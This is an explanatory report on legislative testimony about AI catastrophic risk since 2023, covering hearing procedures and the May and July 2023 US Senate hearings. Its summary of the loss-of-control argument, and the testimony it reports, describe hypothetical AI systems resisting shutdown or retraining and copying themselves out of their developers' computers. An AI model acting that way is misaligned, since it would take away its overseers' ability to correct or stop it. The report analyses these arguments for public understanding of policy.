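# Recorded legislative testimony on AI risk since 2023

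## How legislative hearings work and what records they leave

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and former employees of AI companies have told legislators, on camera, that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They have testified in both chambers of the US Congress, before committees of the UK Parliament and, in 2026, before the New York City Council. Members of the European Parliament have debated the same danger among themselves. In this testimony, catastrophic risk means the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is the part that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

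Few of these speakers had long to make their case. A witness in the US Congress has about five minutes for an opening statement, a member in a European Parliament debate often has one minute, and a witness before a UK committee usually makes no opening statement.

### The argument at full length

The loss-of-control argument holds that capable, misaligned AI systems could escape human correction and cause catastrophe. It has five steps.

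1. **Systems may exceed human ability.** Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary between speakers. There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. AI far more capable than people in nearly every field goes by the name of superintelligence.
2. **Nobody can yet reliably set or check the goals of these systems.** Developers shape a system through training on examples and feedback; they do not write its goals down line by line. Good behaviour in tests is then compatible with more than one underlying aim. A mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend is called misalignment.
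3. **A capable system with the wrong goal has reason to resist correction.** If its operators switch it off or retrain it, it will not reach the goal, and this holds for almost any goal. A system that plans well would therefore tend to avoid both outcomes, without any malice or fear of death.
4. **People may lose control.** Resistance by a weak system is a nuisance. Resistance by a system that outperforms its overseers at persuasion or at breaking into computers could succeed, and there may be no second attempt.
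5. **Competition pushes developers to deploy anyway.** A company or country that stops to solve the problem in step 2 risks falling behind one that carries on, so knowing about the danger does not by itself prevent it.

The word "may" in the first and fourth steps matters because the argument claims a risk rather than predicting an outcome. A critic can also disagree at several points. One can accept that machines will surpass people but expect methods for checking their goals to improve in time. One can also grant that the checking is poor but doubt step 3, because a system might be very able without pursuing anything persistently. Step 3 is probably the least familiar to a lay listener, but without it, the leap from "we can't verify its goals" to "we could lose control" sounds far-fetched.

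The misuse argument is that AI could help people with bad aims cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, by supplying skills they lack. It does not require the AI to have aims of its own.

Both arguments can lead to licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release models above some threshold. The European debate centered on the related question of how to regulate foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. The final EU AI Act calls them "general-purpose AI models".

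### A hearing in the US Congress

Witnesses testify to Senate committees only by invitation. Staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends each one a formal letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide to arranging witnesses. Under a Senate rule that dates from 1970, a majority of a committee's minority-party members can demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose. An older guide in the same series, the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015), describes the rule as a "backstop" to negotiation between the two parties, which settles the witness list in the vast majority of cases.

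Committees generally want a range of views, but they are free to invite only witnesses who agree with each other, and they sometimes invite a celebrity to attract the press. A Senate panel is therefore a poor sample of expert opinion. If every witness agrees that AI is dangerous, that may be partly because of how the committee chose them.

Each witness submits a prepared statement, the written testimony for the record, at least one day ahead. Committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, the witness gives an oral statement, normally a short summary of the written one. The Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), says that most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings. The Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the best-known AI hearings, is an exception. On 16 May 2023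 the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked his witnesses to stand and raise their right hands, which he called "our custom on the Judiciary Committee", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The oath matters more for statements of fact, such as what tests a company ran before a release, than for forecasts, which are guesses even when the witness is honest.

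Questions follow in timed rounds. Senate rules set no limit, but several committees set their own, often five minutes for each senator. House rules give each member five minutes with each witness. Blumenthal announced seven-minute rounds on 16 May. Committees commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some call on senators in order of arrival. The subject can therefore change every few minutes, even if the last answer was incomplete. Senators also use the time to speak, and Blumenthal began his own round with three paragraphs of remarks before asking a question. Committee staff often draft the questions, so a question's wording is imperfect evidence of what the senator asking it believes.

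Members can also send witnesses questions for the record, which the witnesses answer in writing after the hearing. Senator Thom Tillis, whom the record of 16 May does not list among those present, sent questions to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and received answers. The video of the hearing does not include this written exchange.

The committee may then publish everything together as a hearing print, the official record. In the print for the 16 May 2023 hearing, dated 2024, everything said aloud fits in the first 56 pages. Altman's oral statement takes up less than two pages, and his prepared statement takes up thirteen. The written questions and answers run from page 86 to page 174. After them come letters and reports that Blumenthal submitted, including a report of more than 1,250 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

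Other records of what was said are available sooner. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open meeting within 21 business days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The testimony on committee websites often omits the questions and answers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*, but the archived webcast shows the whole hearing. Congress.gov has also carried these webcasts since 2024.

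In the meantime, journalists publish their own transcripts, which may contain errors. Hendrix (2023) published *Transcript*, a rush version of the 16 May hearing, on the same day and told readers to confirm quotations against the video. Some of its errors change the meaning. In the print, Blumenthal calls for "accountability or liability", but the rush version has "accountability, reliability", although his next sentence is about holding companies liable. Senator Josh Hawley speaks in the print of AI capacities "under development" in the United States and China, but the rush version has "underdeveloped", which nearly reverses the sense.

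The print looks closer to what the two men meant, but it is tidier than live speech. It has "going to" where the rush version has "gonna", and it gives Senator Lindsey Graham's only remark during the opening statements as a well-formed sentence, where the rush version has a broken phrase. Only the recording preserves the exact wording, pauses and tone of voice.

### A select committee at Westminster

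A House of Commons select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of government departments and other matters. It usually starts by publishing a call for written evidence that lists the questions it wants answered. Anyone may reply, and the committee often chooses its witnesses from those who do. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), questioning begins almost immediately. Witnesses do not use slides, and committees generally prefer to skip opening statements, so a witness who planned one should consider sending the material in writing. Staff brief witnesses a few days beforehand and can usually tell them informally what the committee is likely to ask.

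Each House of Commons committee decides which member asks which questions, rather than giving every MP a fixed slot to use freely, so one MP can stay with a theme. *Witnesses and oral evidence*, the House's guide for MPs, also says that questioning is for drawing evidence out of witnesses and that members should keep their own views for the committee's report. MPs no doubt stray from this aim, but in the American round a speech by the senator is a normal use of the time.

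In this format, witnesses do not have to summarize their case in five minutes, but the questions determine which parts of their argument they present and in what order. If nobody asks why a machine would resist correction, the committee may never hear the reason. However, a session can last two hours, and a witness who lacks an answer can supply it later in writing. The committee ordinarily publishes such additions as written evidence.

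Parliamentary committees can take evidence on oath but rarely do. They rely instead on the rule that knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House. Under parliamentary privilege, evidence that a witness formally gives to a committee cannot be the basis of a civil or criminal case against them. This protection could matter to a former employee with a confidentiality agreement.

The House of Commons streams public sessions on parliamentlive.tv and keeps the recordings there. The committee publishes a transcript on its website within days, much sooner than a printed hearing appears in the United States. The transcript numbers each question, as in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), which also links to the video on its first page. Witnesses may correct the record by sending a note, which the committee adds as a footnote or a separate document. The original answer stays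 in the transcript, so readers can compare the two.

### A plenary debate in the European Parliament

The European recordings are of plenaries, which are sittings of the whole Parliament. Members address one another and the other EU institutions, and no outside expert testifies or answers questions. The recordings are therefore weaker evidence than hearings of what researchers think about AI risk, but better evidence of what lawmakers had understood of the argument.

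Political groups receive one portion of the speaking time in equal shares and another in proportion to their size. Members who belong to no group receive an allocation derived from those two portions. *2 Amendments of László TRÓCSÁNYI related to 2024/2000(REG)* reproduces this last part of the formula in a proposal to change it. Each group divides its minutes among its speakers, many of whom get about one minute each. The President of the sitting can also call on other members who catch the eye, and a member can raise a blue card to put a question to a speaker. Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's files, distinguishes both from the speeches on the official list. The Parliament changed its speaking-time rules in 2024, according to its research service (EPRS, 2024), but the two debates on the AI Act took place before the change.

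Interpreters in the European Parliament translate as members speak. Under the rules in force in June 2023 (European Parliament, 2023), the Parliament broadcasts each sitting live with the sound from every active interpretation booth, and keeps the video and those soundtracks online until the end of the next parliamentary term. The written verbatim report gives each speech in the speaker's language. Until 2012, the rules provided for its translation into all the official languages; *EP Rules of Procedure, Rule 181 and 182* (2012) records the decision to end that.

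An English quotation from a European Parliament debate may be the member's own English, an interpreter's version produced under pressure, or someone's later translation. The difference can be large for a phrase such as "loss of control". Speakers also have five working days to correct the typescript, and the rules, unlike the Commons guidance, do not require a separate note of the change. The Parliament's *Debates and Video* page offers the reports by date, and the rules require a link from the video to the text, so the two are easy to compare.

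### The recordings

The list below gives the main recordings from these three legislatures and the records that go with them. The witness names and documents for July 2023 come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's page, *Oversight of A.I* (2023).

| Date | Body | Witnesses | Video | Transcript | Written evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Committee website | Hearing print (2024); rush transcript by Hendrix | Prepared statements and answers to questions for the record, in the print |
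| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) | Committee website | Published hearing record, on the committee's page | Prepared statements, on the committee's page |
| 12 September 2023 | Same subcommittee | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) | Committee website | Hearing print, by usual practice | Prepared statements |
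| 17 September 2024 | Same subcommittee | Helen Toner and William Saunders (both formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google) | Committee website and Congress.gov | Hearing print, by usual practice | Prepared statements |
| 2023 to 2026 | Committees of the UK Parliament | Panels that differ by inquiry | parliamentlive.tv | Committee websites | Submissions on committee websites |
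| June 2023 and March 2024 | European Parliament, plenary debates on the AI Act | None; members speak | Parliament website, with interpretation | Verbatim report in the original languages | None from witnesses |

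## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

The hearing opened with a recording of what sounded like Senator Blumenthal reading a short speech about technology outpacing regulation. Blumenthal then explained that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the text and that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio. He found the result impressive, but asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Vladimir Putin or a Ukrainian surrender.

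The demonstration was about people using AI to deceive others. Blumenthal then listed harms, most of which he said the country had already seen, such as disinformation, impersonation fraud and housing discrimination. His "biggest nightmare" was huge job losses.

Senator Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether AI would resemble the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said that nobody in the room knew. The comparison allows for catastrophe, but both inventions do nothing until people use them and neither has goals, so it does not help a listener picture a machine that resists correction. A few minutes later, Altman took up the hopeful half of the comparison and said that AI could be "a printing press moment".

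### The opening statements

Altman said that the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks". He described more than six months of testing before the company released GPT-4, its newest model at the time, and said that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful. He suggested, for example, that Congress might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability. He left his other proposals to his written testimony. In this statement, he did not say what a more powerful model might do that would justify a licence, and he did not mention human extinction, which he had written about before.

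Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that could hurt people most, which the law would have to define clearly. Consumers would know when they were dealing with an AI system, and companies would have to assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public.

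Marcus, a psychologist and neuroscientist who had also founded AI companies, was the most pessimistic of the three, though his worries were mostly about existing systems. He said they would produce "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before" and threaten democracy. He also said that even their makers did not entirely understand how they worked, and that they were unreliable. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another had told a user posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

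Marcus's case, unlike the loss-of-control argument, does not depend on AI becoming very capable, and several of his examples are of systems failing. He also raised the issue of trust, saying that OpenAI had once promised to work without any need for financial return but seven years later was "largely beholden to Microsoft". He therefore wanted independent scientists to examine systems before their release. He said that AI safety might eventually need an organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

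During questioning, Senator Durbin took CERN to be an "international arbiter of nuclear research". CERN is a laboratory with no authority over anyone else's work. Altman supported Marcus's call for something global but cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A laboratory might discover how to make AI safe, whereas an inspectorate could only check compliance with rules that people already knew how to write. The discussion moved on without anyone separating the two ideas.

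### The "worst fear" exchange

Blumenthal asked the first questions. After one about independent testing, he quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He immediately suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own great worry. Then he asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

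Blumenthal had asked Altman what his nightmare was and whether he shared the senator's concern about jobs. Altman first answered the easier question, about jobs, without naming his nightmare. He expected a significant effect on employment, though he thought it very difficult to predict what form this would take, and he believed that the jobs that came afterwards would be better. He asked the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", good at tasks but not at whole jobs. That may have been true of GPT-4, but the line Blumenthal had read out was about machines more intelligent than people.

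Montgomery then spoke about preparing workers for AI. Marcus returned to the testing question before disagreeing with Altman about jobs. He said that new technologies had always created new work before, but that AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs in the long run. He gave the timescale as "maybe let's say it's 50 years", which sounds more like a placeholder than a forecast. He ended by saying, though he was not sure the rules allowed it, that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

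Blumenthal asked Altman whether he wanted to respond. Altman returned briefly to jobs, then said his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

No one asked Altman how the technology might go "quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and hoped the rest of the industry would follow OpenAI and IBM in coming forward. Hawley, who spoke next, began by establishing that he and Altman were both from Missouri. Later in the round, Durbin quoted "quite wrong" back to Altman as one of several descriptions that were "hard to forget", but he used it to ask which government agency could cope. Raw Story's headline, *OpenAI CEO reveals his biggest fear to Senate panel*, seems to overstate how much Altman revealed, since he had named neither extinction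 nor any way the harm might come about.

### The source of the quotation

The line comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post Altman wrote when he ran Y Combinator, an investor in young companies. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* dates the post to February 2015, before he started OpenAI. The line is the first sentence of his argument, and the heading above it is a warning to fear machine intelligence. He does not mention employment in the post.

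Altman meant the sentence literally. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to arrive than superhuman machine intelligence but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could wipe people out without being evil, because most goals could make use of resources that people need, just as we kill bacteria without ill will when we wash our hands. He also expected survival to be a useful subgoal for many programs, and noted that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical", and was unsure whether to expect this in ten years or a hundred.

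This states most of the loss-of-control argument, including the step about resisting correction, in a few hundred plain words. Altman could have given a short version in reply to Blumenthal or, more easily, after Marcus prompted him.

In *Technology predictions*, Altman ended a list of famous forecasting errors with the view that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous". He had written about jobs separately, in a slightly earlier post on the same blog, *The Software Revolution*. There he argued that software would "create wealth but destroy jobs", and that any new jobs would be so different that meaningful planning was almost impossible. So Blumenthal's interpretation of the quotation was wrong, but Altman had been much more pessimistic about employment on his blog than he was in his testimony.

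### Licences for models or rules for uses

For most of the first round, the senators asked about more immediate harms. Hawley asked whether language models could predict voters' opinions and help campaigns change them, and Altman called the power of models to persuade and manipulate one of his "areas of greatest concern". Senator Marsha Blackburn pressed him on songwriters' copyright. Senator Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address.

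The sharpest policy disagreement arose when Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power. He said that nobody can simply build a reactor, because a commission licenses them, and asked whether companies should need a licence for AI tools and whether an agency should issue and revoke it. Altman said yes to both, and Marcus agreed about the agency. Montgomery said that she "would have some nuances". Graham interrupted her repeatedly until she said that she did not think a new agency was needed and that some tools might require a licence.

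Other senators were more receptive to Montgomery, and her case was stronger than that exchange suggests. She told Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and that waiting for a new body could delay action on present harms. A company that discriminates in lending or hiring is liable whether a person or a program made the decision. Her approach also matched the EU's draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses.

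Coons replied that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Senator Mazie Hirono asked how a rule about uses would distinguish writing a joke from helping with election fraud, since the same system can do both. Hirono ran out of time before Montgomery could answer. Montgomery later told Senator Cory Booker, when he pressed her, that she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a specialised agency alongside the existing ones.

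Hirono's objection is about misuse. Regulating AI by its uses addresses loss of control even less well, because a system may escape its operators before anyone has put it to use. Altman touched on this later, when he said that OpenAI saw no reason to fear creating something dangerous while training its next model, but that this "may happen". A rule that applies where technology meets society, as Montgomery put it, would come too late in that case. Montgomery was not trying to address loss of control, and no senator asked her to.

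One difficulty with licensing is where to set the threshold. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what a law would cover. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would need to change as methods improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do. Pressed for examples, he offered the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Both abilities are much harder to measure than computing power. Taken literally, his first example might also have covered GPT-4, since a model doesn't need to be very capable to persuade somebody of something.

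### Kennedy's three hypotheses

Senator John Kennedy raised human extinction more bluntly than any of the witnesses had. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this may not stop Congress from regulating it enthusiastically and doing damage, and that there is likely a "berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" that could use AI, deliberately or not, to "kill all of us and hurt us the entire time that we are dying". He then asked what two or three rules each of them would make as king or queen for a day.

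In Kennedy's third hypothesis, as the Senate Judiciary Committee printed it, people use AI to kill. This is a version of the misuse argument, although the word "unintentionally" also allows for an accident.

Montgomery began with transparency, and Kennedy kept interrupting to ask what she meant by it and which rules she had in mind. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also proposed an agency that could recall systems already in use, and public funding for research on making AI trustworthy. Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw licences. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release and audits by independent experts.

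Altman's example of a test was whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get the copy out of its developer's computers. This was perhaps the most important technical remark of the day. Such a test makes little sense for a mere tool, but it does if the worry is that operators might one day try to switch a system off and find it also running somewhere else. Altman had been asked about berserk people, and he did not explain how the test related to that question. The test would also measure only whether a model can escape, not whether it has any tendency to try.

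Kennedy asked Altman to send him the details. He then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." Kennedy also asked whether Altman made a lot of money.

### The long term and the pause letter

Altman gave his plainest account of licensing to Senator Hirono, who could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. He agreed that what models could do in 2023 did not require a licence. He wanted licensing for models that came closer to AGI, which he thought governments should treat as seriously as other very powerful technologies. Hirono said that AGI could bring "major harms", but neither she nor Altman described one.

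In the second round, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think the technology had got that far. Altman said it was appropriate to have spent the day on current risks, but that the more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal, who said he had spoken to Altman privately, added that the greater danger might be closer than many people appreciate. He may have mentioned jobs earlier to get to the subject he cared about most, since it seems unlikely that he had never heard of any other danger.

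Hawley then listed harms of AI "even in its current form": lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked about an open letter that he described as calling for a six-month halt to all AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter, pointed out that it covered only systems more advanced than GPT-4. He said he had signed it "spiritually, not literally", to draw attention to the problem. He wanted to hold back the release of AI systems to something like 100 million people without outside review.

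Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly, because a pause of fixed length leaves open what happens when it ends. He preferred standards that a model must meet. He also said that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. This statement may have been accurate, but it committed him to little. In the comments on *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, one reader points out that having no plans to do something is weaker than planning not to do it, and another that OpenAI confirmed its work on GPT-5 almost exactly six months later.

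Blumenthal warned against a "flat stop sign" while adversaries moved ahead, and Booker said that nobody was going to pause. Marcus agreed with Booker.

### Why Altman asked for regulation

TechCrunch remarked that week that most chief executives beg Congress to leave their industry alone, and Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman may have asked for regulation because he believed what he said, or because he wanted to help write rules that would suit OpenAI and hinder its competitors.

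The best evidence that Altman was candid at the hearing is his post from eight years earlier, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which set out recognisably the same plan he gave Kennedy in 2023. In the post, a sequel to the one Blumenthal quoted, he urged every government to regulate superhuman machine intelligence and wrote that the United States would "need a new agency to do this". Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers without a network connection, with outsiders reviewing parts of the code. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* covered the post the day it came out, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) did so the same week, so he did not invent the position for the Senate.

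Altman also lacked the most obvious financial motive. When Kennedy asked about his pay, Altman said that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) later reported the same and called it unusual. An executive without shares can still want his company to win. Near the end of the hearing Marcus, who was not an ally of Altman's, volunteered that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting beside him, in a way that television did not convey. This remark is some evidence about Altman's fears but weaker evidence about the policy.

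Marcus described how a sincere-sounding request for regulation could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. He warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Hawley thought American agencies were normally captured in this way and wanted to let people sue AI companies instead. Altman replied that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects should be free of rules that only a large company could handle. This answers part of the objection, but a small company that wants to catch up must eventually cross the threshold and face a licensing process that its established rivals had helped to design.

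OpenAI was certainly trying to influence lawmakers. Altman dined with dozens of them the night before the hearing, according to Fortune (2023), and was about to tour capitals on six continents. In July, OpenAI joined Microsoft, Google and Anthropic in a trade body. Confino (2023) described it in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* as possibly the first true AI lobby. None of this shows bad faith, since someone who honestly wanted regulation would also meet with legislators.

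OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act is evidence of what the company wanted from an actual bill, and it deserves more weight than anything Altman said about hypothetical legislation. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), published in TIME five weeks after the hearing, reported that the company had worked to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. TIME got the documents behind the report through freedom of information requests, and some of OpenAI's proposed amendments appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*. Today's General Counsel's *OpenAI Begged for AI Regulation and Then Lobbied to Water It Down* (2023) recounts that the company had been pressing European officials for lighter treatment of its general-purpose systems since 2022.

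A defender could answer that there is no contradiction, because Altman had told Hirono on the record that licensing was for future systems. Soon after the hearing, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international body for superintelligence and asked governments to exempt models below a significant threshold from licences and audits. The blog Jabberwocking called this "pie in the sky", arguing that superintelligence was the better part of twenty years away and that Altman wanted to regulate nothing else. That is a little unfair to his testimony, because a model that helps to create a biological weapon could arrive long before superintelligence. Still, keeping rules light for now and reserving strict ones for future systems was also the least burdensome position OpenAI could have taken.

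Both explanations are probably partly right. Altman's fear looks real and predates the company, but the rules he asked for were ones OpenAI could comfortably accept. Marcus moved towards the harsher view. In August 2024 he looked back on the hearing in a Guardian column, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people* (Marcus, 2024), whose full headline included a warning to be very afraid.

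Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down. The senators were largely friendly. In 2023 he had reasoned that the need for a licence grows with the power of the models, so by 2025 the case for one should have been stronger.

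## The Senate hearing of 25 July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Ten weeks after Altman testified, the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two senior academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Senator Blumenthal, who in May had wondered aloud whether Altman's line about the end of humanity was really about jobs, brought up human extinction himself in his opening remarks in July.

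Senator Richard Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut and around the country kept calling AI "scary". He would tell them about cures for diseases, but they fixed on the science-fiction image of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating". He thought the witnesses' prepared statements reinforced these fears, though he also called the statements objective. At this point, the transcript by Hendrix has "human extension" where the official Senate Judiciary Committee record has "extinction".

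One of Blumenthal's examples was a device "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". This resembles the third step of the loss-of-control argument, but in that argument nobody has to program the resistance, so a listener who pictures a reckless programmer will look for the wrong remedy.

Senator Hawley instead prioritized workers, children, consumers and national security. He described "the true nightmare" as a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and act as governments.

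### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Amodei grouped the risks of AI by when they would arise. He said bias, loss of privacy and misinformation were already present. In the medium term, people could misuse systems that were getting better at science and engineering. In the long term, truly autonomous models might threaten humanity. He spent most of his statement on the medium-term risks, which he said combined "imminence and severity".

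Amodei argued that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that this is one of the things that keep us safe. Anthropic had spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts and found that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that they would fill in "all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

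Amodei's warning depends mostly on the extrapolation. The study behind it was Anthropic's own, and he gave no results that a senator could check, though there are good reasons not to publish such results. He also assumed that would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge. Someone can know every step of a laboratory procedure and still fail at it, because the work takes practice. If lack of practice is the main obstacle, a chatbot that supplies all the knowledge would increase the risk less than he feared.

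Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. He also asked it to require new models to pass rigorous safety tests before public release, including tests by outsiders and by national security experts in government, and to fund research on measurement, for example at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He said the research was needed because it was hard to detect everything a model could do without first releasing it widely, which is what creates the risk. That difficulty also complicates his testing proposal, because a model could pass a mandatory test and still be dangerous.

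### Bengio's shorter timetable

Bengio, who helped develop the deep learning methods behind modern AI, began by saying that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many other leading researchers. They had expected human-level AI to be decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades.

Bengio based his argument on the early end of this wide range. He said that if the answer was five years, there would be too little time to deal with the threats to democracy, national security and "our collective future". This is reasonable, since one can prepare for an early date without thinking it the most likely. But the surprise about ChatGPT mainly shows that the old estimates were poor, and the new estimates come from the same people.

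He said severe harm could come from malicious people using AI or from a system developing strategies that are "misaligned with our values and norms". He did not describe such a strategy. To support the warning, he cited Altman's remark from May but changed "quite wrong" to "terribly wrong".

The most original part of his statement was a list of four factors that governments could act on:

- **Access:** who can use powerful systems, and what duties and incentives they have to use them safely.
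- **Alignment:** how far a system acts as people intend.
- **Raw intellectual power:** how capable a system is, which depends on its algorithms, computing resources and data.
- **Scope of action:** how much harm a system can do, either directly, for example through the internet, or indirectly, through people.

The list is useful because controlling one factor can partly compensate for failing to control another. A government that cannot verify alignment can still limit who runs a system or what it connects to. However, a very capable system might persuade people to act for it, so limits on its connections would offer less protection as its abilities grew. Bengio also did not say whose values count as "ours".

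Bengio wanted action "preferably in the coming months". He called for national and international rules with licences and independent audits. He also called for much more safety research, and thought the world should spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Since no regulation would be perfect, he wanted several secure laboratories to research defences against rogue AI under multilateral oversight.

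### Russell on control

Of the three witnesses, only Russell made loss of control the main subject of his statement. His statement starts at 50:55 in the video, according to *AI Regulation* (2023) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he directs.

Russell said that for most of the field's history, AI researchers built systems whose workings they understood. In the last decade, they had turned to training circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, whose internal workings "remain a mystery". He said that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon, but he gave no date. He did not think that language models were AGI, but he called them a piece of the puzzle.

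Russell put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". That is about 140 years of world output, at roughly $100 trillion a year. He did not explain the calculation aloud, but a figure that large only makes sense as a total of gains over many years. It is probably best read as a rough statement of motive, since companies will not stop because of a warning if AGI is worth anything like that much.

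Russell was referring to a warning from Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control once they surpassed our abilities. Russell compared this to an email from an alien civilization announcing its arrival, to which humanity had sent an out-of-office reply. He then asked how people can keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

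Russell explained how AI can go wrong using the "King Midas problem". Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. An AI system may likewise pursue exactly the objective its designers gave it, with results they never wanted. Russell said, for example, that social media algorithms trained to maximize clicks had learned to manipulate users and polarize societies. He considered language models worse in one respect, because nobody knows what their objectives are. He said they learn by imitating people and "probably absorb all-too-human goals".

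The social media example is easy to follow, but he stated it more firmly than the evidence allowed. Later in the hearing he told Senator Amy Klobuchar that researchers could not get the data they needed to study such effects, and that one platform had negotiated with his group for three years and then withdrawn. He also did not explain why a machine with a bad objective would be hard to stop. A system that copied human goals might resist being switched off, because those goals include staying alive.

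Russell supported licensing, outside testing, a national agency and an international body, and he added four rules:

1. People have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
2. No algorithm may decide to kill human beings, above all where nuclear weapons are involved.
3. Systems need a kill switch, which operators must use if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
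4. Any system that breaks the rules comes off the market, whether it has defamed a real person or helped terrorists build a biological weapon.

A kill switch is harder to use on the systems that most need one, since it may not reach a system that has already copied itself to other machines. A recall cannot undo an attack. Russell answered that the rules were an interim measure until researchers developed AI that is "provably safe and beneficial", which governments could then make compulsory. He did not say how long that might take.

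### What the senators asked about

Blumenthal opened the questioning by praising Russell's alien analogy. He said that the aliens' email was really a siren, and that people had to do something to control AI. He then said that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election, and asked each witness about threats to the 2024 election.

The table follows the order of the questions. Senator Jon Ossoff was present, according to the official record, but asked none.

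| Round | Senator | Subject | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blumenthal | The 2024 election | No |
| First | Hawley | Google's stake in Anthropic, Microsoft's in OpenAI | No |
| First | Klobuchar | Fake election videos, voice scams, access to platform data | No |
| First | Blackburn | Privacy, self-regulation, musicians' income | No |
| Second | Blumenthal | Superhuman AI and defences against it | Yes |
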